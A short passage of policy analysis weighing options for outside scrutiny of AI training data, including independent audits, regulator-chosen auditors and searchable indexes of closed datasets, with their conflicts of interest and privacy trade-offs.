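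An independent auditor paid by the developer could examine the whole dataset every year, including for dull problems that bring academics no credit. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, though not of training data. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and may check only what the contract lists. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and billing the developer. It would also have to require publication of the results, or outsiders would still learn only what the developer chose to tell them.

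Letting people search closed data without downloading it would open the data to the most people. A developer could run an index like infini-gram's on its own servers, so that a patient, for example, could look for her own name. The list of works in the Anthropic settlement let authors look for their own works in a similar way, on a small scale. Such a tool is easy to use and doesn't circulate new copies of the data. But people can search only for what they already suspect, and a stalker can search for somebody else's name. Returning a count instead of the surrounding text would limit that harm but make the results harder to interpret. The developer could also leave embarrassing files out of the index, and an outsider who got no results couldn't tell. A paid auditor or vetted researcher could check the index against the data used in training, which is a much smaller job than auditing the data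 itself.
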